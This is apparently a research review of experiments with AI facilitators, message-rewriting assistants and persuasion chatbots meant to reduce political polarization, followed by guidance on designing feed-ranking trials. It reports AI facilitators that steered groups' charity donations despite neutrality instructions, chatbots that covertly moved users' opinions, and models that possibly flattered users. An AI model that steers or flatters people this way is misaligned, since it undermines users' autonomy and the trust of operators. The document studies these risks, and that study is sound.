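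*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) runs a similar mediator for five rounds with AI agents that stand in for lawmakers. The agents' positions stay fixed, so the simulation can show whether drafts improve but not whether people would change their minds. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in earlier systems had to read, write and come back. Delegation saves that effort, but people who delegate may miss the chance to learn why others disagree.

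### Dynamic Deliberation

The Stanford working paper *Beyond Moderation* describes Dynamic Deliberation, which lets group members talk to each other, whereas the Habermas Machine keeps them apart. After a round of discussion, an AI writes consensus statements and participants vote on them. The AI then proposes points for the next round, chosen to refine and extend the areas where agreement is emerging.

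Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. This is encouraging because we might expect them to resent a system that looks for common ground.

The facilitator's choice of focus deserves more scrutiny than the statements do. If a group discussing immigration votes for faster visa decisions but splits over how many visas to issue, a facilitator that builds on emerging agreement would spend the next round on how to speed up decisions. The group might never discuss the number of visas. D'Ignazi and colleagues' popularity rankings had a similar feedback loop. A designer could counter this by reserving one round for the largest remaining disagreement.

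### The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform doesn't seek agreement at all. It grew out of Deliberative Polling, a method in which a representative sample of people discuss an issue and answer the same survey before and after. Between 2018 and 2025, more than 30,000 people used the platform, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Eight to 15 people usually meet by video, and the software manages the discussion with a few fixed rules:

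- **Turns.** Members join a visible queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds.
- **Nudges.** If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a prompt. A member who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private one.
- **Arguments.** The screen shows arguments for and against each proposal, which the organizers have checked in advance. Some nudges ask about the argument the group has discussed least.
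- **Pace.** Any member can call a vote to move on, which passes with more than half of the responses and at least two votes in favor. The software moves the group on anyway at 120% of the planned time, or at 100% for the last topic.

The software uses AI to transcribe the discussion, track which arguments have come up and flag possibly toxic remarks, but a human supervisor decides what to do about those remarks. It has no AI character that speaks to the group, and it doesn't summarize or correct anyone. At the end, members may write and rank questions for a panel of experts, but they never have to agree on a policy.

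The software's objectives are equal participation and coverage, constrained by transparency. The developers considered a weighted queue that would have shared speaking time slightly more evenly, but chose a simpler one because people could see how it worked. The software also skips some nudges at random, which lets the developers estimate how well nudges work by comparing members who received one with those who didn't.

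For Finland's Citizens' Parliament in 2023, researchers compared the platform directly with human moderators. They randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform. Participants discussed drug policy and taxes on fuel and driving. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. An audio-only trial in Nepal produced mostly similar results.

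In Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, the political scientist Kaisa Herne calls automated moderation viable and considerably less expensive than the alternatives. Opinions shifted similarly in all three settings, which supports using the platform in place of human moderators when an organizer wants informed opinions on a limited budget. The result can't show which rules matter, because all three settings had moderation. Similar opinion shifts also don't guarantee that people spoke equally or reasoned equally well.

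### Dividing real money with an AI in the room

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested facilitators in live discussions. In November 2025, groups of three people helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three of the charities, chatted by text for five minutes, then privately split the budget again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations, which gave members a reason to agree.

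The researchers ran two experiments with 879 people. The smaller one, with 204 people, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same short prompt. The larger one, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. In one strategy, the facilitator summarized what members had said. In the other, which the researchers call principles-based, it watched for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and had a remedy for each. Every group experienced all three conditions in random order.

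The table shows averages per round in the larger experiment. Consensus is Krippendorff's alpha, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| | No facilitator | Summaries | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in consensus during the round | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of turns) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Turns taken by the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
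| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Neither strategy changed consensus significantly. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but by these scores the groups with the principles-based facilitator gained less than the groups with no facilitator. A rough 95% interval for the benefit of summaries, treating the rounds as independent, runs from −3 to 9 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a moderate one remains possible.

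The task also left a facilitator little room to increase agreement. In at least half of the rounds without one, the group talked freely and finished in perfect agreement. The Habermas Machine's comparison group couldn't talk, which helps explain why the machine appeared to have a larger effect.

Participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The principles-based facilitator diagnosed uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite a quiet member 251 times, although it didn't send a message after every diagnosis. Here too, room for improvement was limited, because the average variance without a facilitator corresponds to a spread of only about 1.5 turns around an average of five. Turn counts also don't measure whose ideas the group adopted.

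### How a neutral facilitator moved the money

Facilitation did change where some of the money went. The share members gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and there were 18 possible comparisons (nine charities and two facilitators). But both p-values were below 0.001, under the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 0.003.

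The prompts told both facilitators to be neutral and not to introduce ideas. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators steered groups through repetition. Facilitators often restated a split that one member had proposed, which could make an unusual number look like the group's starting point.

One discussion from the smaller experiment shows how this can happen. One of the three members proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had split the money equally between the animal charities, but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits, and the first member then said that 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini asked whether everyone was comfortable with giving the orphans nothing, though it also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share. Within three minutes of the start, all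 three had agreed to give the orphans nothing. They might have agreed on this without Gemini, so the transcript doesn't prove that Gemini influenced the outcome.

GPT-5 mini was more direct. It opened one round by offering three complete splits, and a member answered with just the letter of one. Its instructions were to help the group reach an exact split, and they included no rule against making suggestions.

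It is hard to say what a neutral result would have been. Groups without a facilitator are an imperfect standard, because a confident member can also steer a discussion. If a facilitator draws out a quiet member's objection, the group might move money for a good reason. An operator who sees a shift should therefore read the transcripts and check whether the facilitator repeated some members' proposals more often than others'.

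### Why satisfaction is a poor objective

At the end of the larger experiment, participants were significantly more likely to choose a facilitated round as their favorite. Those who preferred the summaries mostly praised the structure they provided, and those who preferred the principles-based facilitator mostly praised its questions. Inclusion was the second most common reason in each group and the most common overall, with 196 mentions. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, because participation hadn't become more equal and participants had felt no more heard when asked right after each round.

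That name may be slightly too strong. A member who speaks no more than before can still be better understood if a summary includes her point. But if she reports feeling included, that isn't evidence that she had more say.

The smaller experiment shows more clearly the risk of choosing a facilitator by popularity. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku, although they felt slightly more heard in the rounds with Haiku (4.3 against 4.1) and those groups gained at least as much consensus. The two preferred models also took up more of the discussion. Gemini wrote 82% of all the words in its discussions and GPT-5 mini wrote 85%, compared with 65% for Haiku.

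Ratings also depend on things other than what the facilitator does. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* showed people simulated arguments followed by a facilitator's message, labeled as coming from an AI or a human. People rated the same messages as less warm and less competent when the label said AI. They preferred messages that acknowledged feelings, connected the two sides or invited people to take the other side's perspective, and liked appeals to community norms least. A live experiment is under way to test whether the preferred messages improve conversations.

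Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people will leave discussions they dislike. In Parisi and colleagues' larger experiment, the people who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator. An operator could set a minimum satisfaction rating, then choose among the facilitators that meet it by their effect on participation, coverage or the decision. A model trained to maximize ratings may learn to give warm acknowledgments and tidy summaries whether or not they help.

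### Pressure on people who disagree

A facilitator that maximizes agreement can easily succeed by getting the minority to give in. In a group of five, moving one dissenter is less work than moving the other four toward her. Maximizing agreement is also open to an objection in principle, since legal scholars or philosophers who defend deliberation may value it for letting people reason freely, whatever they conclude. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument of this kind by Volpe, who notes that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus.

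The Habermas Machine offers the best evidence on whether this happens. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into positions on a line between agreeing and disagreeing, then estimated the minority's weight, $w$, in each group statement:

$$s = w\,m + (1-w)\,M$$

Here $s$ is the statement's position, $m$ is the minority's and $M$ is the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements, it rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement favored the majority, the minority criticized it, and the revision took the criticism into account. If the minority is at −1 and the majority at +1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28, so it still leans toward the majority.

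In the 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, participants also said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The private format probably helped, because participants could disagree with the group without doing so in public, which they couldn't do in a live chat.

People's own opinions nevertheless moved toward the majority overall. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments, so this doesn't prove that people felt pressure to agree. The study found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved toward the majority. All of these results come from small groups of British strangers with nothing at stake. They are also averages, so a minority could do well overall and still be ignored in some groups.

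*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore calls for guarantees that hold in every discussion, so that a minority can always avoid the statements it dislikes most. One way would be to let any part of a group remove drafts in proportion to its size. In the voting-age example, the two opponents are 40% of the group, so they could remove one of the three drafts. They would remove A, and B would then beat C by three votes to two. However, the guarantee covers only the drafts on offer, and the paper questions whether the 16 that the Habermas Machine sampled for each election were enough.

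An operator can also redefine success to include describing disagreements accurately, so that the facilitator has no incentive to eliminate them. The 2026 follow-up notes that common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another.

### Which ranking findings carry over

Several problems with ranking objectives have close counterparts in group discussion, but researchers have tested only some of them there.

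| Finding about ranking | Counterpart in a facilitated group | Evidence in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by stated preferences may not make people feel better about opponents | Members may prefer a facilitator that doesn't improve the outcome | Tested by Parisi and colleagues |
| Items near the top get more clicks | Proposals that a facilitator repeats get more support | Suggested by transcripts |
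| Popular items rise and become more popular | Building on early agreement crowds out other subjects | Plausible but untested |
| Total approval can override a smaller group | A majority-rule election can pick a statement the minority rejects | Measured for the Habermas Machine, with reassuring averages |
| Classifiers misread some dialects | A model predicts some members' preferences less accurately | Expected from other research on language models |
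| Feeds with less hostile content can slightly warm feelings toward opponents | Facilitation might do the same | Not a main outcome in either Tessler and colleagues' or Parisi and colleagues' experiments |

The last row limits what readers can conclude about polarization. The Habermas Machine reduced issue polarization within groups, but that doesn't show that members came to like their opponents more. The charity task had no opposing parties, so it doesn't show this either.

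Adding arguments is the kind of facilitation most like ranking, because the system selects them from a list. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested it in two preregistered experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five chatted for ten minutes, some with a bot that introduced arguments by asking whether members had considered them. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when the researchers disclosed that it was an AI, which shows that a facilitator can improve coverage when given that objective.

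The Stanford platform's nudges also favor whatever has had the least attention, the reverse of a popularity ranking. Not every argument deserves equal attention, since a group may have skipped one because it was weak. Whoever writes the list of arguments also decides which ones can count as missing, much as Stray and colleagues had to decide which news outlets to add to people's feeds. An organizer can reduce that influence by having supporters of each side check the list before the discussion starts.

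## Objectives for AI that rewrites messages or talks with one person

Rewriting assistants and private chatbots work with one participant at a time, unlike AI facilitators, which address a whole group. Their objectives range from making a conversation partner feel understood to changing the user's opinion. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

### Rewriting a message without changing its position

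In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran an early test of a rewriting assistant, described in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023). They recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for a text chat. In some pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. On every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three new versions. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that people can legitimately hold other views, and one was more polite. All three were meant to keep the writer's position. For example, "Background checks are useless" might become "I can see you care a lot about safety, but I don't think background checks work."

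Writers could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their own words, and they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Partners of writers who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did. Partners also became more willing to respect opponents' views in general, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions. The larger figure applies only to people who kept talking that long, 44% of participants. The writers didn't rate the conversation higher, but they became about as respectful of opponents as their partners did.

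The researchers intended the assistant not to change anyone's views on guns, and it didn't. They found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

The objective here was to make the partner feel understood, but a writer can send "I can see you care a lot about this issue" with one click, without understanding the partner. If a platform offered such phrases in every chat, people might start attributing them to the software and stop finding them reassuring, but the experiment was too short to test this.

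A rewriter could also change more than tone. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary political messages and studied how people in the United States and Britain replied. Messages that gave reasons, kept a good tone and showed willingness to compromise were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to get a high-quality reply. But an assistant that adds reasons or offers a compromise changes what the sender said, so it could no longer claim to leave the sender's position alone.

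### Whose views a suggestion reflects

Suggested wording can also affect who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) ran 60 online sessions with 557 people from across the United States. In each session, small groups discussed a divisive political statement in four three-minute rounds. After every round, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

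In a third of the sessions, people wrote without help. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages under one of two objectives. Individual assistance prompted the model to reinforce the user's stance, even if it was divisive, and not to seek compromise. Under relational assistance, the suggestions had to fit the user's view while acknowledging other members' points, finding common ground or using a cooperative tone.

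The main outcome was how far people sorted themselves by opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that people share groups only with those who agree with them, and 0 means that group membership is unrelated to opinion. Relational assistance lowered the score by an average of 0.135, a significant difference from the unassisted sessions, while individual assistance had no significant effect. Huq and colleagues still conclude that individual assistance increased clustering, because the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than in unassisted sessions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that relational assistance reduces clustering.

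Participants rarely changed their opinions, so the mixing came from where they chose to go. Relational assistance made messages more positive, including those people wrote themselves. Participants who sent many positive messages tended to be in more mixed groups in the next round, though this is only a correlation.

A company that judged the two assistants by activity would choose the individual one, which raised the number of messages by up to 38%, compared with 20% for the relational one. But the individual prompt was more combative than an ordinary writing aid, so the result may not apply to suggestions in everyday messaging apps. People in mixed groups do not necessarily feel goodwill toward each other, and the study's main outcomes did not include feelings about opponents.

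### Four objectives for a private conversation

A chatbot has more ways to influence a user than a rewriting assistant because it can supply its own arguments. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, instructed a chatbot to move users to the midpoint of an opinion scale. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested chatbots that argued against the user's most extreme position, some of which also listened receptively. The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* describes a chatbot that asked Socratic questions, which prompt users to explain their own reasons. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, gave a chatbot a party affiliation and a position that users would not expect from that party.

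| Objective | Participants, all conditions | Compared with | Effect right after the chat | About a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the user to the midpoint (Walter, first experiment) | 811 | A chatbot that validated the user's opinion | 0.39 points closer to the midpoint of a 7-point scale (0.42 SD) | Still significant |
| Disagree while listening receptively (Hruschka and Appel) | 1,035 | A chat about firefighters | Less extreme positions (0.27 SD) and warmer feelings toward people who disagree (0.23 SD) | Not measured |
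| Ask for the user's reasons (*Beyond argumentation*) | About 5,000 | AI grammar correction, among others | Extreme participants became more moderate | Mixed |
| Contradict partisan expectations (Kim and colleagues) | 1,983 | A chatbot from the user's own party that agreed | Gap in warmth between the parties 3.1 to 5.3 points smaller | No longer detectable |

The effects can't be ranked, because the outcomes and the comparison groups differ.

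### Moving users toward the midpoint

In Walter's first experiment, in December 2024, Americans gave their views on support for Ukraine on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win), with 4 meaning that support should stay at its current level. People who chose 4 did not take part. The others could talk for up to six minutes with GPT-4o, which received each user's answer and a set of fact-checked arguments for moving toward the center from either side.

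Most users didn't change their answer, so the average effect comes from the minority who did. The evidence that the effect lasted a month is fairly convincing, because Walter disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey and 70% of the participants took it. Users said they better understood people with very different opinions, but they felt no warmer toward them and were no more inclined to think they shared the same morals.

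A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with a human who earned a $1 bonus for persuading the participant and with a plain text listing the same arguments. The text produced the largest shift, but Walter found no significant difference among the three. This result is useful to designers because text is cheaper than a chatbot and easier to inspect.

The second experiment is weaker evidence that any of the three methods worked, because it had no untreated group. Everyone started away from the midpoint, so people who answered carelessly the second time would often have landed closer to it by chance. Even the human persuaders moved 0.12 points toward the center.

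### What arguments change and what manner changes

Hruschka and Appel separated the effect of hearing counterarguments from that of how a chatbot delivered them. In early 2025, they asked Americans about Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, then had a chatbot challenge each person's most extreme answer. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another hedged its claims, acknowledged the user's points and asked questions.

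Both versions made positions less extreme by almost the same amount (0.28 SD for the blunt one and 0.27 for the receptive one), so a designer who measured only positions would have thought them equally good. But users of the receptive version rated people who disagreed with them 0.55 SD more warmly than users of the blunt version did. The receptive version's ratings were only 0.23 SD warmer than those after the chat about firefighters, so more than half of the 0.55 SD difference seems to come from the blunt version making feelings colder.

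The receptive version also made people more willing to talk with a human who disagreed with them (0.29 SD more than the blunt version). The researchers took all their measurements right after the chat, so these benefits may have been brief.

A Socratic chatbot leaves more of the arguing to the user. In the first experiment in *Beyond argumentation*, it moderated extreme positions on gun rules related to mental health more than reflective writing, grammar correction or an AI that helped users regulate their emotions did. In the second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter ID, participants with extreme views who used the chatbot also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

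*Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), a registration that appears to describe the first of these experiments, describes prompts meant to encourage more reflective and coherent arguments. The transcripts suggest that users moderated their views because they considered more perspectives, while the quality of their arguments did not explain the change. Opinions on other issues hardly changed, so a platform might need a separate conversation for each issue.

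The side the user argues also matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. With an AI partner, people who defended their own view became less polarized than those who played devil's advocate (0.21 SD), probably because the AI then supplied the opposing arguments. Research on classroom debates, by contrast, favors making students argue against their own view. Overall, talking with the AI did not reduce polarization more than writing an essay alone, though only 58 people wrote essays.

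### Contradicting partisan expectations

Kim and colleagues had each user choose an issue and discuss it with a chatbot that spoke for one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with the user. The table shows effects relative to a chatbot that spoke for the user's own party and agreed with the user. Warmth is on a 100-point thermometer and satisfaction on a 5-point scale. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

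| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −2.3 | about +0.8 | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 | −0.71 |

An opponent who agrees with the user produces the change most designers want, while an ally who disagrees mainly makes users like their own party less. Users' positions did not change in any condition.

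The last row is hard to explain if broken expectations cause the effect, because people expect an opponent to disagree. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's civil tone helped, and the effect disappeared among users who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The two unexpected chatbots did have a 2.7-point advantage when the conditions were pooled, but the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

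Every participant talked with a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how any of these conversations compares with having no conversation. The agreeable ally may have widened the gap, which would explain some of the difference. That would be a warning about chatbots that flatter their users, but it would also make the other three look better than they are.

The only effect that remained after at least four weeks was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them saw their party as further from their position.

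This objective could also mislead users about how common a view is. Suppose 10% of Republicans share a Democrat's view on tariffs. A chatbot that always speaks as one of those Republicans could lead the Democrat to think they are common. A designer could avoid this by including real polling figures in the conversation.

### Why the middle is a contested target

Moving people toward the middle reduces issue polarization, which is a different aim from reducing hostility. Walter's first chatbot changed people's positions but not their warmth, while Kim and colleagues' chatbots did the reverse. A designer therefore can't assume that achieving one aim will achieve the other.

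The middle is also harder to defend as a goal. A midpoint depends on the wording of the question. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, it was US policy as of December 2024, so the same prompt would pull users toward a different policy after every change in aid. Walter argues that people who want less polarization can't agree on any other target, that the center of a scale is a natural neutral point, and that the midpoint was the most popular answer before he screened out the people who chose it. These are reasonable grounds for using it in an experiment, but a policy isn't right just because it is popular.

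On some questions, the midpoint between two sides is indefensible. Hruschka and Appel say that depolarization is not a worthwhile goal when one side's views conflict with a democratic constitution, as racist views do, or when a minority is struggling for equal recognition. In the second case, a chatbot that sought the midpoint would be asking the minority to accept part of its exclusion.

An instruction that treats both sides the same can also shift overall opinion toward one side. People with strongly pro-Ukraine views were more likely than others to moderate their views. A government or company that deployed such a chatbot widely could therefore reduce public support for Ukraine, even if it intended only to move people toward the center.

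The charge of manipulation applies to the method as well as the target. Users couldn't see the prompt that told the chatbot which position to move them toward. The chatbot knew their views and could choose its arguments accordingly, so supporters and opponents of aid might each have heard only one side of the case. In the study's defense, the arguments were fact-checked and participants had agreed to a political conversation with an AI. People using an ordinary app have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Walter warns that the same techniques could also increase polarization. A developer would only need to change the target and the arguments in the prompt.

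Asking users whether they felt manipulated is not enough, because someone who has been steered skillfully may not notice. In *Beyond argumentation*, people felt as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as in the other conditions, but the effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their views and were easily swayed by political leaders. This matters because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab offers Socratic dialogue on deliberation.io, a platform it has used with partners in the US and Ghana.

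A chatbot designed to reduce hostility could still mislead people by misrepresenting their opponents to make them more likable. But this objective leaves users' policy positions alone, which is why Argyle and colleagues chose not to aim at persuasion. A designer who still wants to inform opinions can state that goal and show both sides' arguments. Walter's plain text on immigration showed both sides' arguments and moved people at least as far as the chatbot did.

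### Comparing an AI's influence with a deliberative poll

A chatbot that explains a policy well will change some minds, so it is unrealistic to require that it never influence opinion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging that influence against Deliberative Polling, the method behind the Stanford platform for group discussion. Participants in these polls read balanced briefings, discuss them with people who disagree, and question competing experts. The benchmark treats the resulting opinion changes as an example of legitimate influence, so people can use it without first agreeing on which opinions are correct.

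For each policy proposal $q$, the benchmark takes the change in average opinion:

$$\Delta_q = \bar{y}_{q,\text{after}} - \bar{y}_{q,\text{before}}$$

It calculates this separately for the poll and for people who talked with an AI, then tests whether the two sets of changes are correlated across proposals.

The researchers used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, about either a set of proposals or travel. They did not instruct the models to persuade. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on US political issues (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such pattern, and the six models had similar effects.

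The polls had reduced polarization, narrowing the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, but the AI conversations left the gap about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

An invented example with two parties of equal size shows how an AI can match a poll on the benchmark and still drive the parties apart.

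| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| After talking with an AI | 8.0 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

A match also doesn't show how the AI changed people's minds. It could have used misleading arguments that happened to push people in the same direction as the poll. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls. They add that a mismatch isn't always bad, since an AI might give people better information than the poll did.

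The choice of proposals also limits the benchmark. About half concern how chatbots should behave, a subject on which an AI adviser has a conflict of interest. The researchers left out immigration and other issues where the facts had changed since the last poll, so the benchmark omits some of the most heated disputes. Its results also depend on what experts chose to include in the briefings, and all the participants were American.

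The experiment tested models as ordinary discussion partners, not chatbots instructed to depolarize. Developers of such chatbots could run the same comparison, but should report the gap between the parties as well as the change in the average.

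## Designing a trial that can detect the effect

Stray and colleagues tested altered feeds for months and found that they reduced polarization by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. An operator who tries a similar objective on a few hundred people will probably detect no effect, even if the objective works. A useful trial needs enough participants, a feed that really changes what they see, and a plan for detecting effects that a comparison of individuals can't show.

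### Four ways to run a trial

Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, use their own judgment to rate methods of social media research on a three-level scale for nine properties, including realism, control and independence from the platform. Realistic methods tend to give outside researchers little control, and methods that give them full control tend to be artificial.

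| Route | What the researcher controls | What the trial misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the platform | Potentially the whole ranking system, on phones and computers | Anything the company refuses to test or disclose |
| Browser extension | The posts that appear on a computer, and their order | Phone use, and posts the platform considered but didn't send |
| Custom feed on an open network | Every step of that feed's ranking | Time spent on other feeds, and people who don't use the network |
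| Simulated feed | Every post each participant sees | Friends, habits and long-term use |

Only a platform can change the feeds of millions of people at once. But its staff make the changes, and they may alter the ordinary algorithm during the trial, as Facebook's staff did in 2020. Outside researchers should get a written promise that the platform will log every ranking change and let them publish any result.

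A browser extension needs no such agreement, but it has to work quickly. Facebook sends posts five at a time, so Stray and colleagues' extension fetched and displayed 10 posts before fetching 35 more. It could not move any of the later posts into the first 10. Pages took one to two seconds longer to load, even for the control group. The team raised the delay gradually over each participant's first two weeks so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't drive people away.

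When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's operator and displays the list of posts the operator returns, so the operator can randomly assign users to different rankings. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed of posts about research papers that attracts about 1,000 people a day without advertising or payment. Its users are mostly interested in science, so a political trial on such a feed would have an unusual sample. They can also switch to another feed at any time, and about half stopped coming back after the first week.

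A simulated feed, a mock site where recruited participants read posts the researcher has chosen, is a cheap way to eliminate weak objectives. If a ranking doesn't change feelings when people read every post and answer questions immediately, there is little reason to expect an effect in a busy real feed. Researchers can then test the objectives that pass in an extension or custom feed, and after that on a platform.

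### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each of two equal groups is about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the true effect in standard deviations. The 2.8 is 1.96, the threshold for significance, plus 0.84, the margin that gives an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. If the effect is half as large, the trial needs four times the sample.

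Surveying participants before the trial reduces the number needed. Someone who rates political opponents at 20 in September will probably rate them near 20 in January, and the analysis can remove that predictable part of the variation. If the ratings in the two surveys have a correlation of $r$, the required sample shrinks to $1 - r^2$ of its original size.

| True effect (SD) | People per group, no baseline survey | People per group, baseline correlated 0.8 |
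|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 141 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | 564 |
| 0.042 | 8,900 | 3,200 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,700 |

The original plan for Stray and colleagues' trial was to have about 1,500 people per arm, enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The effects turned out to be much smaller. Greenwood and Garg's feed had 3,241 regular users by September 2025. Even if all of them answered surveys, including a good baseline survey, a trial with two equal groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 SD or more.

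Planners should check the units of any published effect before they use it. Stray and colleagues' 0.027 probably understates the effect in standard deviations (SDs) of their index. They standardized each answer before averaging, but the published components (0.025 for warming to opponents and 0.028 for cooling toward allies) suggest that they didn't standardize the average again, and an average usually varies less than the answers in it. The thermometer gap is easier to interpret. It fell by 1.48 points and had an SD of 35.07, so the effect was 0.042 SD. A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.042 SD would need 3,200 people per group, compared with 7,700 for 0.027 SD.

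These totals count people who answer the later survey, not everyone who signs up. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and about 5,000 people answered their later survey, so each response cost roughly $80. At that price, recruiting two groups of 7,700 would cost about $1.2 million. The number of available participants may also be a limit, since the team says it practically exhausted the American market research industry's supply for a few weeks.

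It is better to plan for the smallest effect that would change the decision than for the effect a designer hopes to see. If an operator would adopt an objective for a gain of 0.05 SD, a null result is informative only when its confidence interval excludes 0.05 SD.

### What pooling gains and hides

Stray and colleagues combined five algorithms into one comparison with the control group. This reduced the standard error to 0.012, from between 0.017 and 0.019 for individual algorithms. If every algorithm had a true effect of 0.027, the pooled comparison would have about a 60% chance of detecting it, while a comparison using one algorithm would have about a one-in-three chance.

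With so little power, a significant result for a single arm is likely to exaggerate the effect. An estimate had to be at least 0.033 to 0.037 to reach significance, so if the true effect was 0.027, any significant estimate would overstate it. The two significant estimates, 0.042 and 0.044, may be overstated for this reason.

A pooled estimate may also not match the effect of any individual algorithm. If one of five algorithms reduced polarization by 0.10 SD and the others had no effect, the average reduction would be 0.02 SD. A harmful algorithm could cancel out a helpful one. Pooling can show whether changes of this general kind work, but an operator has to adopt a specific algorithm.

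Choosing between two objectives that both work takes far more people. To distinguish an effect of 0.04 SD from one of 0.03, a trial would need about 157,000 people per arm, or 56,000 with the baseline survey, so only a platform could run it.

Researchers compare every treatment arm with the same control group, so that group should be larger than any single treatment arm. For comparing single arms with the control group, the most efficient ratio of control group size to arm size is the square root of the number of treatment arms, or about 2.2 for five. Stray and colleagues assigned twice as many people to the control group as to each treatment arm.

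### People who leave and people who miss the treatment

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but attrition can make them different. Suppose a feed has no effect on anyone's feelings but drives away an extra 2% of its users, whose hostility is 1 SD above average. The remaining users will be about 0.02 SD less hostile than the control group, so the feed will seem to reduce hostility. Comparing each person with their own baseline removes this error, unless the people who left were also the ones the feed was making angrier.

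Stray and colleagues found no significant difference in survey completion between the groups. But with about 1,400 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 3 percentage points, so they can't rule out a gap of 2 points. Even if completion rates were equal, the kinds of people who dropped out could differ between groups.

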